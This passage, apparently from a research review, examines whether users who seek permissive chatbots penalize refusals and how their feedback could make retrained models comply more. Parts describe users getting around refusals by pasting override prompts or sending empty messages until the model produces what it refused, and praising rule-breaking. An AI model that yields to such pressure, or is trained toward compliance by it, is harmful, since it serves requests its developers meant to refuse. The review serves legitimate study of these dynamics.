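The higher shares of risky conversations for the two "mini" models in the last column do not necessarily mean that these models attracted more people with risky requests. For the first two models, Kireyev also reports how many addresses the risky conversations came from. They came from 3,441 addresses (37 percent) with GPT-4o and 1,796 (26 percent) with GPT-4o-mini. Those addresses averaged fewer than two risky conversations each with GPT-4o and about four with GPT-4o-mini.

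This pattern best fits the second explanation, in which regulars stay and casual visitors stop coming back. But the first two samples overlap in time, and all three cover periods of different lengths, which may account for some of the difference in repeat use. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o-mini refused less than GPT-4o. The classifier Kireyev relied on labeled 13 percent of GPT-4o-mini's responses to risky openings as refusals, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o, but a second classifier did not label most of those GPT-4o-mini responses as refusals.

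The evidence on individual users also favors the first two explanations over the third. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users' habits barely changed over several months, though they did not study a product that had loosened its rules.

### What people's votes imply about their choices

Users' votes between two anonymous replies are better evidence of preference than traffic, because default settings, low prices and brand names can't influence them. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used these votes to estimate how refusal policies affect models' market shares. The votes come from LMArena, the later name of the site that produced the LMSYS log.

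Kireyev and Vitorino use a discrete choice model, which assumes that people pick the option they value most and adds a random element for everything the researchers can't observe. They model whether a user sends a safe or a risky prompt, and which model the user picks as giving the best response after accounting for the chance of a refusal. They then use the estimated preferences to simulate a market in which companies set different rules.

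A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a strict model's answers are worth 2 points to users, a permissive but weaker model's answers are worth 1 point, and a refusal is worth −1. Using the same formula as for a reward model, the strict model wins this share of ordinary requests:

1 / (1 + e^(−(2 − 1))) ≈ 73 percent.

Now suppose the strict model refuses half of all risky requests and the permissive model refuses none. On a risky request, the strict model is worth an average of (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 points, less than the permissive model's 1 point. The permissive model now gets 62 percent of risky requests but only 27 percent of ordinary ones. If one request in ten is risky, risky requests make up about 20 percent of the permissive model's traffic and 5 percent of the strict model's.

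That gap is nearly as large as the one between Vicuna-33B and GPT-4, even though in the example the same people made the same requests and only divided them between two models. Their feedback would still be split unevenly, so the permissive model's developer would receive far more votes on risky requests than its size would suggest.

Kireyev and Vitorino's results follow the same logic. They find that proprietary models give better responses and hold larger market shares than open models, which anyone can download. But proprietary models also refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, the market could become more concentrated around proprietary models. In the invented example, making both models refuse half of the risky requests cuts the permissive model's total share from 30 to 28 percent.

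This is the most direct support for the claim that refusals push users toward permissive models. However, LMArena's voters compared replies from two unnamed models and did not choose a product. Inferring market shares from these votes requires assuming that people outside the site would know which models refuse, could switch easily and have the same tastes as LMArena's voters. The category of risky prompts may also include both love scenes and forgeries, and users might react differently to refusals of each.

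The results also depend on whether people use one chatbot or several. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, built a similar model from LMArena votes to study quality and style. He ran it under two extreme assumptions, first that people choose the best model for each request, and then that they pick one company for everything. He estimated that users became 38 percent better off between July 2024 and July 2025 under the first assumption and 54 percent better off under the second.

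If the romance writer picks a chatbot for each request, she will use the permissive one for love scenes and the strict one for everything else. If she wants a single chatbot, she will switch to the permissive one only if love scenes matter more to her than whatever the strict one does better. For most people, what the strict one does better may matter more. Caoui estimates that gains in models' intelligence account for 61 percent of the average user's benefit over that year, and the rest comes from such things as tone and formatting.

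### Shared conversations from five products

Real products come with prices, habits and reputations, so they are a harder test than anonymous votes. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, collected 142,808 conversations from five products by searching web archives for links that users had made public. They ran the same two classifiers that Zhao and colleagues had used on WildChat:

| Product | Conversations | User turns flagged by OpenAI's tool | User turns flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI's tool |
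|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 14,415 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Claude | 946 | 2.7% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.8% |

Grok is the product most associated with looser rules, and OpenAI's tool flagged messages from Grok users most often, though barely more often than messages from Gemini users. Claude's users rank highest under Detoxify, but with only 946 Claude conversations, a few long and explicit ones could have produced that result. Perplexity's low rates probably reflect its purpose as a search tool, since 63 percent of its users' messages seek information.

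Grok stands out more for its replies than for its users' messages. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.3 percent of Grok's replies and 4.0 percent of its users' messages. For each of the other four products, the two rates are within about half a percentage point of each other. Grok may therefore write more explicit or offensive text than the other products without its users asking for much more of it.

These figures can't show that permissive models attract these users, because users chose which conversations to share. People have good reason to keep erotica they write with a chatbot private, but may post an outrageous reply because it is outrageous. They may also share Grok conversations for different reasons than Claude conversations. In that case, the table reflects differences in sharing as much as differences in use, and Grok's small lead could easily be a coincidence.

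### Role-play on open models

The service OpenRouter gives its customers access to hundreds of open and proprietary models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) that passed through it. Customers select the model for each request, so this traffic reflects deliberate choices better than the LMSYS log does. However, the person choosing may be an app's developer rather than its users.

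Role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open models handled in 2025. It was a much smaller part of the traffic for Anthropic's models, where programming and technology accounted for more than 80 percent. Proprietary models' share of all role-play tokens fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent by late November. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models appeal to role-players partly because these models often have weaker content filters.

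Most of this role-play was not labeled as sexual. Across all models, nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens were labeled as role-playing games and 15.4 percent as "Adult". If the adult share of role-play was the same for open models, about 8 percent of open-model tokens were adult content (0.52 × 0.154). The true figure may be higher, because open models may receive more than their share of adult material and the classifier was given only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

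Counting tokens also exaggerates the number of people involved. In a long role-play, each new request usually repeats the earlier conversation, so the count includes the same text many times. The labels come from a sample of about 0.25 percent of requests, from customers who agreed to the analysis in exchange for lower prices. These customers may care more about price than others.

Price is also the main rival explanation for the move to open models. Aubakirova and colleagues describe role-play as a high-volume, low-cost use, which makes cheap models attractive whatever their rules are. Several strong open models came out in the same months, and their quality would also have drawn users. The move is consistent with users seeking permissive models, but the study had no access to the text of the conversations and did not measure refusals, so it can't show how much of the move was due to content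 filters.

If permissive models retain role-players better than other models do, a model used mainly for role-play should keep an unusually large share of its customers. Role-play and casual chat often make up more than two-thirds of the traffic to DeepSeek's models. But Aubakirova and colleagues found no stable group of early DeepSeek customers like those of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept about 40 percent of one early group into the fifth month. Some DeepSeek customers left and later came back, perhaps after trying alternatives. The retention figures don't separate role-players from programmers, so they weaken the second explanation only a little.

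Data on xAI, the company behind Grok, show that other changes can easily be mistaken for a permissive model attracting users. For most of the period, programming made up most of xAI's traffic on OpenRouter, often more than 80 percent. Role-play became noticeable only in late November 2025, when some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the change to an influx of people who were not developers. If Grok's user numbers grew after xAI allowed sexual content, it would be just as hard to tell whether the new policy was the cause.

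### Explicit chatbots on FlowGPT and Character.AI

Explicit chatbots can draw heavy use. On FlowGPT, a website where people build and share chatbots, creators can tag their chatbots as "not safe for work" (NSFW). In *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 376 English-language chatbots with this tag. The site reported an average of 70,343 conversations per chatbot, or about 26 million in total. Most of the chatbots were characters for role-play, and others wrote stories, made images or were advertised as doing anything the user asked.

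The researchers selected these chatbots in a way that favored popular ones. Because FlowGPT personalizes its results, they searched for "NSFW" in May 2024 from four accounts, two of which they had used for more than a month to follow such chatbots. They excluded any chatbot with fewer than 1,000 conversations. They also had no comparison group of chatbots without the tag, so their average can't show whether explicit chatbots were more popular than others on the site.

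Some users may not have wanted the sexual content they received. Li and colleagues also read 307 conversations that users had made public and found that certain chatbots produced explicit material without being asked. A classifier would still flag those conversations, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the user wanted more. The study shows demand for explicit chatbots, but it can't show that FlowGPT's users left a stricter product to find them.

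Character.AI's usage suggests that romance and intimate role-play can be hugely popular on a mainstream product even when many users think its rules are too tight. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* examined 1,468 of the platform's most popular chatbots in 2025 and found a median of 28.8 million message exchanges per chatbot, though this can't be compared directly with FlowGPT's count of conversations. In Reddit posts, some users complained that the chatbots became sexual when they didn't want them to, while many others complained that there wasn't enough sexual content. A more permissive rival might attract the second group but put off the first.

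## Do users penalize refusals?

People usually prefer a reply that does what they asked, and when voters pick a winner, refusals lose most of the time. The penalty is harder to find in users' next messages. Refusals also lead some users to end the conversation, but only with some models. These studies don't identify permissiveness-seeking users, so they can't show whether those users dislike refusals more than other users do.

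### Votes between two replies

The clearest evidence comes from explicit feedback. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the site behind the LMSYS log. In each comparison, a user saw two replies to a single prompt and voted for one or declared a tie. Pasch left out longer conversations, in which a user might have been trying to get around a refusal.

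To find refusals, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then labeled 3,500 replies by hand. He separated technical refusals from what he called ethical refusals, in which the model declined for legal, moral or safety reasons. A reply that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical. A refusal kept its label even if the model explained it or suggested an alternative, as long as the model didn't attempt the task. If the model voiced a concern and then attempted the task, he called the reply a disclaimer. For example, one model wrote that it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formula.

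Pasch trained a classifier on these labels. It matched his labels on 88 percent of the replies he set aside for testing, and he used it to label the rest of the data.

| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
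| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 8 percent of their comparisons and lost 51 percent. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, they won only 4 percent. Many of the ties probably come from prompts that both models refused. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14 percent of the time. In a reward model fitted to these votes, those odds correspond to a score about 1.9 points below that of the competing replies.

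Refusals also tend to be short, and some models that refuse often may be worse in other ways. Pasch therefore adjusted for the length of both replies, how closely each matched the prompt, which model wrote the reply, and what kind of reply the other model gave. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because people find them moralizing or patronizing. But even if people didn't mind the tone, they might vote more heavily against ethical refusals because the rival model's answer is more likely to give them what they wanted. If one model declines to write a cruel joke, a rival that writes it has satisfied the request. But if one model declines to give today's gold price because it has no live data, a rival that names a price may be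 making it up.

The penalty was smaller for longer refusals. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length (a typical difference between replies) raised the chance of winning by 9 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity to the prompt raised it by only 1.6 points. Even with the gain from length, a refusal that started with an 8 percent chance of winning would still be far below the 36 percent for an ordinary reply.

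The penalty also varied with the request. OpenAI's moderation tool left 70 percent of the prompts that led to ethical refusals unflagged, and Pasch says these often involved lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals of these prompts won 7 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for flagged prompts. Among the flagged categories, refusals won 17 percent of the time for hate, 15 percent for illegal activity, 11 percent for harassment, and 5 percent each for sexual content and violence.

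These differences fit Pasch's interpretation that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly harmful. But 51 percent of the comparisons involving illegal activity ended in a tie, compared with 38 percent for unflagged prompts. It was probably more common for both models to refuse when the request was illegal, and a user can prefer one refusal to another without wanting either. Pasch doesn't report how often refusals beat ordinary replies in each category, which would show whether users accept refusals of harmful requests more readily.

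The figure for sexual content is also weak evidence. It is based on 42 refusals, so a 5 percent win rate is about two wins. Pasch's table gives exactly the same rates of wins, losses and ties for violence, which had 234 refusals, so one row may be a copying error.

Many of the refused prompts were mild, so much of the penalty may reflect over-refusal. Someone who asked for a harmless joke and voted against a refusal was not necessarily looking for a permissive chatbot. The votes show strong pressure against refusals, but much of it may come from ordinary users.

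### What users write next

Most chatbots show one reply at a time, so a developer can't rely on such votes alone. It can look for implicit feedback in the user's next message, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) did for WildChat and the LMSYS log in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They counted praise for the previous reply as positive feedback. Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for something the reply had left out. They also trained models on the feedback, with mixed results.

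The researchers first labeled about 110 conversations by hand. More than half of the later user messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. They then used GPT-4o-mini to look for feedback in a much larger set.

To see what people were praising, Liu and colleagues compared three groups of 1,000 user messages from each log: those whose replies drew praise, those whose replies drew negative feedback, and a random sample. They scored each message for toxicity with an automatic tool called Perspective. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers also read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests.

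In the LMSYS log, many of the messages that led to praise were attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to do more. A developer that treated all praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for breaking its rules.

In WildChat, the messages that led to praise scored 0.55 for creativity on average, compared with 0.24 for random messages. Much of the praise may therefore have been for stories, in which violent or sexual language could raise the toxicity score without anyone being harmed. The study doesn't separate praise for such stories from praise for help with a crime.

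The praise detector was also inaccurate. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues had labeled by hand, only 26 percent of the messages it marked as praise were praise, and it found only 32 percent of the actual praise. Errors this large would usually shrink the measured difference between groups, so the true gap in toxicity could be larger. They could also create a gap where none exists if the detector tended to misclassify messages like "yes, keep going" in explicit role-play as praise.

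Liu and colleagues found no sign that people complain about refusals, though one might expect them to if they praise compliance. They took 1,000 model replies from each of the same six groups, converted each reply into numbers representing its meaning, and used an algorithm to group similar replies into clusters. The cluster that contained refusals held about 2.5 percent of the LMSYS replies and less than 1 percent of the WildChat replies. Refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before praise or in the random sample. They concluded that people mostly complain about poor answers, not refusals.

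If that is right, a refusal is no more likely to draw a complaint than any other reply. However, clustering could easily miss refusals. Stock refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" should cluster together, but a refusal that discusses the user's novel at length might be grouped with other replies about novels. A partial refusal would be even harder to find.

Other counts suggest that clustering missed many refusals. Pasch's classifier labeled 5.9 percent of Chatbot Arena replies as refusals of either kind. Kireyev, whose study of risky opening messages also covered the LMSYS log, had a language model judge each reply. It labeled 6 to 22 percent as refusals, depending on the chatbot, with 9.5 percent for Vicuna-13B, the most common model in the log. For ordinary WildChat traffic, his range was 2 to 6 percent, but those models were newer than the ones Liu and colleagues studied.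 All these counts include technical refusals, and classifiers often disagree about partial refusals, so some counts may be too high. Even so, clustering probably missed more than half of the refusals in the LMSYS log.

The samples were also too small to rule out a moderate difference. If 2.5 percent of replies are refusals, a group of 1,000 contains about 25 of them. A gap of up to 1.4 percentage points between two such groups could easily arise by chance, so refusals could have been 50 percent more common before complaints without the study detecting it. Errors in the feedback detector would also have made any difference look smaller, because only 30 percent of the messages it marked as negative were actually negative.

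Another problem is that Liu and colleagues count rephrasing as negative feedback, although people adjust their requests after useful answers as well as after refusals. Kireyev used a language model to sort the messages that users sent after the first reply in conversations with risky openings. Outright complaints made up 8 percent of messages after a refusal and 1 percent after other replies. Messages that repeated or refined the request made up 58 percent after a refusal and 83 percent after other replies. Combining the two types could make refusals look no worse than ordinary answers, even though users complain more often after refusals.

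### Whether users continue

A user who gives up after a refusal may type nothing more, so the log ends there. Kireyev designed his method, RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), to estimate how often refusals cause conversations to end this way.

Once Kireyev accounts for what people asked, users of Koala-13B, an early open chatbot, are about 3 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Without that adjustment, the gap is 21 points, which overstates the effect of refusals because models refuse risky requests more often, and people who make such requests are less likely to continue whatever the model replies.

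His method relies on chatbots usually picking each word partly by chance, which means a model may refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. The LMSYS log contains two conversations in which Vicuna-13B received the same request for a violent gangster's speech. One user left after the model refused, while the user in the other conversation continued after it complied. In WildChat, GPT-4 Turbo received one bizarre request for a cartoon episode ten times, word for word, and refused nine times.

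Kireyev starts with English conversations whose first message has a risk score above his low threshold. He uses a language model to label whether the first reply is a refusal, and records whether the user sent anything afterward. He represents each opening message by its risk score and 1,024 numbers that capture its meaning, so that he can compare nearly identical requests.

Exact duplicates are too scarce to provide an estimate by themselves. Kireyev therefore fits statistical models that predict, for each refused request, how likely the user would have been to continue if the chatbot had answered. The effect of refusing is

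(share of users who continued after a refusal) − (predicted share of the same users who would have continued after an answer).

In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the predicted chance that the user would have continued if given an answer was 29 percent. The user left, so that conversation lowers the estimate.

This works only if no unmeasured factor affects both the refusal and the user's decision to stay. Kireyev can't prove that, but he can calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. For six of his 13 main estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

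Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and conversation sample, and 13 of those combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. The "risk-enriched" samples below contain only conversations with risky openings, which he collected in large numbers. The figures give the effect of a refusal on the share of users who continued, in percentage points.

| Model | Sample | Effect | 95% interval |
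|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risk-enriched | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | WildChat, risk-enriched | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Jan 2024) | WildChat, risk-enriched | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risk-enriched | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
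| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risk-enriched | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risk-enriched | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13B | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | WildChat, risk-enriched | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, refusals lose between 3 and 17 points. The other six rows show no clear effect. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini rules out a loss of even one point, but the interval for GPT-4o-mini in the risk-enriched sample leaves open a loss of 11 points.

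The effect for Vicuna-13B depends on how refusals are identified. When Kireyev used a different classifier, the loss fell to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The losses for Vicuna-33B and the three GPT-4 versions persisted.

GPT-4o's penalty for refusing was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risk-enriched sample. Kireyev takes this as evidence that the penalty depends on a model's users as well as the model. The figures don't establish that people with riskier requests mind refusals less. The two intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. Despite the samples' names, Kireyev also analyzed only risky openings in both, and those in the general sample had a slightly higher median risk score (0.18 compared with 0.14).

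### Persistent users can hide the cost

The estimate for GPT-3.5-Turbo is positive, which would mean refusals made users more likely to stay. The interval is wide enough that the true effect could be negative, but the underlying messages show how refusals can appear to increase engagement.

After a refusal, 78 percent of the non-empty messages that GPT-3.5-Turbo users sent either retried the request or escalated it, for instance by pasting in a prompt meant to override the model's rules. The figure for all 13 estimates together is also 78 percent. But GPT-3.5-Turbo users sent a much larger share of empty messages after a refusal, 41 percent compared with at most 5.5 percent in any other group. An empty message makes the chatbot try again, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, the chatbot often then produced what it had just refused.

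The extra messages came largely from the same people trying repeatedly. When Kireyev compared refused requests only with similar requests from other users, the apparent gain fell from 7 points to 1.9 and was no longer clear.

An invented example shows how such users can distort retention data. Suppose 100 people make a borderline request, and 40 percent of them would continue after an answer. Eighty are ordinary users, and a refusal cuts their chance of continuing to 25 percent. The other 20 are persistent and always try again. After a refusal, 20 ordinary users and 20 persistent ones continue:

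80 × 0.25 + 20 × 1 = 40.

The refusal drove away 12 ordinary users, and half of the 40 people who stayed are trying to get around it. But the developer sees 40 people continue whether the chatbot answers or refuses, and may conclude that refusing doesn't drive users away. If there were 30 persistent users instead of 20, refusals would appear to increase engagement.

In this case, permissiveness-seeking users would weaken the pressure against refusals if the developer looked only at whether people keep typing. A developer that also read the messages would see retries and complaints. Kireyev similarly treats his negative estimates as a minimum for the loss of satisfied users, because much of the activity after a refusal is users pressing the model again.

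RAW measures only whether people continue the same conversation. Someone who leaves after a refusal may come back the next day or have switched permanently to another chatbot. Kireyev warns against applying his numbers to consumer products, because both logs come from research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. He also doesn't separate ethical refusals from technical ones.

The method also needs a model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes doesn't. Llama-2-13B-chat refused risky openings so predictably that Kireyev had too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. If every model always refuses a request, as they should when asked for help growing a dangerous pathogen, RAW can't measure the effect of refusing. Its evidence is therefore limited to requests that models refuse inconsistently, which are mostly borderline or fictional. When a request is plainly harmful,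 the developer usually wants the user to give up.

### How far wording matters

Kireyev compared short and long refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. As in Pasch's votes, users seem to penalize longer refusals less, although Kireyev's two intervals overlap. A model may also give long refusals to different kinds of requests than short ones, so an experiment would be a better test of wording.

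Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran one with 480 people in the United States, who produced 3,840 sets of ratings. Each participant read a neutrally worded request together with a motive for making it. One request, for example, asked for classic jokes. The motive was either to fill a lighthearted coffee-table book or to find jokes that could be reworked to offend particular groups. Participants then saw one of five kinds of reply, which GPT-4o had written in advance:

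- a direct refusal without a reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related, safer information
- partial compliance, which gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on
- full compliance

People liked full compliance best, whether their assigned motive was innocent or malicious. Direct refusals did worst, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance came second and lowered positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explanations and safer alternatives ranked between partial compliance and direct refusals.

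Zheng, Hu and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that anything is being withheld. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice the refusal. They also had no real use for the information, whereas someone who needed it would soon find that the important part was missing and might then be angrier than after an honest refusal.

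The experiment is close to a clean test of whether people reward compliance, because the researchers controlled which reply each person saw. It is less informative about permissiveness-seeking users, because participants were playing a role and the researchers couldn't check how faithfully they kept to it. Assigning ordinary people a malicious motive also doesn't give them the habits of someone who looks for chatbots that refuse less. The results may not apply to erotic fiction either, since the requests concerned offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

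Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that explanations may work only while refusals are rare. They studied technical refusals, in which the chatbot said it had too little information or had found conflicting information. Each of the 599 participants rated replies to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, the chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason.

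People rated refusals poorly even when the chatbot explained them. When it refused twice, a short explanation raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones.

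But participants' overall rating of the chatbot, which covered trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again, was about the same whether it refused or not. Only people with a strong preference for definite answers gave a higher rating to the chatbot that never refused. Users could therefore give many individual refusals bad ratings without liking the product much less, at least over 18 questions in a single session.

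These results may not carry over to ethical refusals, because "that would be harmful" may sound like a judgment of the person asking, while "I couldn't find enough information" describes a limit of the chatbot. Giving an ethical explanation could soften a refusal or make it more insulting. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues found that most of the models they tested justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts the blame onto the user. They studied the models' wording, not people's reactions to it, but the votes in Pasch's study suggest that people penalize this kind of refusal most.

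### AI judges are less harsh than people

Ethical refusals fare better with AI judges than with users. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same Chatbot Arena comparisons to two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each model received the prompt and both replies and chose a winner or a tie.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: wins | Ethical refusals: ties | Ethical refusals: wins per 100 losses | Technical refusals: wins per 100 losses |
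|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 41% | 16 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 62 | 45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 46 | 37 |

The win rates exaggerate the difference because the AI judges declared far fewer ties, so every kind of reply could win more often. The number of wins per 100 losses leaves out ties, and on that measure GPT-4o was still about four times as favorable to ethical refusals as users were, and Llama 3 about three times. Both models' verdicts on technical refusals were much closer to those of users.

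On a reward model's scale, users put ethical refusals about 1.9 points below competing replies. GPT-4o's choices imply a gap of about 0.5 points, and Llama 3's imply about 0.8. The AI judges therefore penalize ethical refusals less than users do, but these refusals still lose more often than they win.

Pasch thinks the judges favor ethical refusals because their developers trained them to refuse in similar situations. Another possible reason is that an AI judge only compares two texts and has no use for the answer, unlike a user who asked for a love scene. Pasch does not argue that either verdict is right. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may treat refusals differently.

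Reward models are less consistent. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested five publicly available ones, along with GPT-4o as a judge, on the same five kinds of reply. They used their own neutrally worded requests and 440 others that look harmful on the surface. Most reward models changed their scores sharply when the prompt stated a malicious motive, and several then ranked a direct refusal first. They often ranked partial compliance last, although people minded it less than any other kind of refusal.

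For requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance highest regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower. A developer that replaced its users' votes with one of these reward models could therefore end up with pressure toward refusing or complying, depending on the model.

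## How could their feedback make a retrained model refuse less?

Votes against refusals push the next model toward compliance only if they outnumber votes for refusals in the developer's pooled data from all users. Permissiveness-seeking users can outvote the rest even when they are a minority, because some people vote far more often than others. How far the model then moves depends heavily on the training setup, especially on which earlier model the developer trains the new one to stay close to.

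### From votes to a compliance rate

Take one class of borderline request, such as dark jokes about a recent disaster. Users see a reply that tells the joke next to a refusal, and they vote for one of them. Let q be the share of these votes that permissiveness-seeking users cast (their vote share). Let a be the probability that one of their votes goes to the joke, and b the same probability for everyone else's votes. The joke's pooled support, P, is

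P = qa + (1 − q)b.

The developer fits a reward model to the votes. In the standard setup, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, the judges count as random draws from one population and share a single set of scores, so the reward model has no record that there were two groups. The usual formula for turning scores into preferences, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also works backward. If a share P of the votes favors complying, the gap between the two scores is

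r(comply) − r(refuse) = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where r is a reply's score and ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is positive when P is above one half and negative when it is below.

The developer then trains the chatbot on these scores. A number β, greater than zero, sets the penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the best trade-off between high scores and this penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If every reply either complies or refuses, and all replies of one kind get the same score, this becomes

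c / (1 − c) = [c₀ / (1 − c₀)] × (P / (1 − P))^(1/β),

where c₀ is the reference model's compliance rate and c is the new model's. Training multiplies the odds of complying by a factor that depends only on the votes and the penalty.

That factor exceeds one only when P is above one half. If a is larger than b, this means that training pushes toward compliance only when

q > (0.5 − b) / (a − b).

The penalty β does not appear in this threshold. A weaker penalty makes the change larger but can't reverse its direction.

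### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose permissiveness-seeking users prefer the joke 90 percent of the time (a = 0.9) and other users 30 percent of the time (b = 0.3). Suppose also that the reference model complies with 20 percent of these requests and that β is 1. The threshold is then (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or one third of the votes.

| Who votes | Vote share q | Support P | Compliance after training |
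|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers are 20% of users, one vote each | 0.20 | 0.42 | 15% |
| Seekers reach the threshold | 0.33 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Seekers are 20% of users but vote 16 times as often | 0.80 | 0.78 | 47% |
| Only seekers vote | 1.00 | 0.90 | 69% |

With one vote per user, the feedback makes the model stricter. If each seeker votes 16 times as often as other users, the same 20 percent of users supply 80 percent of the votes, and compliance more than doubles. Seekers would reach the threshold by voting only twice as often as others. The assumed ratio of 16 is low compared with WildChat, where 2 percent of fiction users produced over 80 percent of the fiction conversations, although people who chat a lot don't necessarily vote a lot.

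The assumption that other users mostly prefer the refusal may not hold. In Pasch's Chatbot Arena data, ethical refusals lost about six of every seven comparisons that had a winner, so b could exceed one half for mild requests. The threshold would then fall below zero, so training would push toward compliance even if no permissiveness-seeking user voted.

Both q and b also depend on the class of request. Almost everyone who asks a chatbot to forge a doctor's signature wants the forgery, so their votes would favor compliance even if such users are rare overall. Their rarity would still offer some protection, because a reward model trained on only a handful of votes about forgeries would score responses to those requests mostly according to its other training data.

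Pooling also discards how strongly people feel. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when judges differ, no method of this kind can recover their average scores for every population, even with unlimited votes. In the example, averaging the two groups' score gaps, weighted by vote share, would lower the threshold from 33 to 28 percent, because the seekers prefer the joke more strongly than the others prefer the refusal.

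### A second round of training

The loop also needs users to respond to the new model. Suppose the product in the third row of the table starts with 1,000 users, 200 of them permissiveness-seeking, and no new users join. After the first round of training, each seeker stays with probability 0.5 + 0.5c, where c is the compliance rate, and everyone else stays with probability 0.7. Seekers become a larger share of users only if c is above 0.4.

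At 47 percent compliance, about 147 of the 200 seekers stay, along with 560 of the 800 others. The seekers still vote 16 times as often, so their vote share rises from 0.80 to 0.81. What happens next depends on the reference model:

| | Original model stays the reference | Last model becomes the reference |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 47% | 47% |
| After round 2 | 48% | 76% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 93% |

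Almost all the growth comes from updating the reference. If nobody had left after the first round, the second would have ended at 47 percent with the original reference and at 76 percent with the updated one. The change in the mix of users adds less than one percentage point in either case.

New arrivals would matter more. If the looser model drew in another 147 seekers, compliance would reach 56 percent in the second round with the original reference and 82 percent with the updated one. With the original reference, compliance could never exceed 69 percent, the rate when only seekers vote. With an updated reference, each round multiplies the odds of compliance again, so compliance keeps rising toward 100 percent as long as P stays above one half.

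The loop can also make a model refuse more. With one vote per user, the first round cuts compliance to 15 percent. Seekers then leave at a higher rate than other users, and their share of the users falls from 20 to 17 percent. After the second round, compliance is 14 percent with the original reference and 11 percent with the updated one. Whether the loop makes a product stricter or looser can therefore depend on which side of the threshold the product starts.

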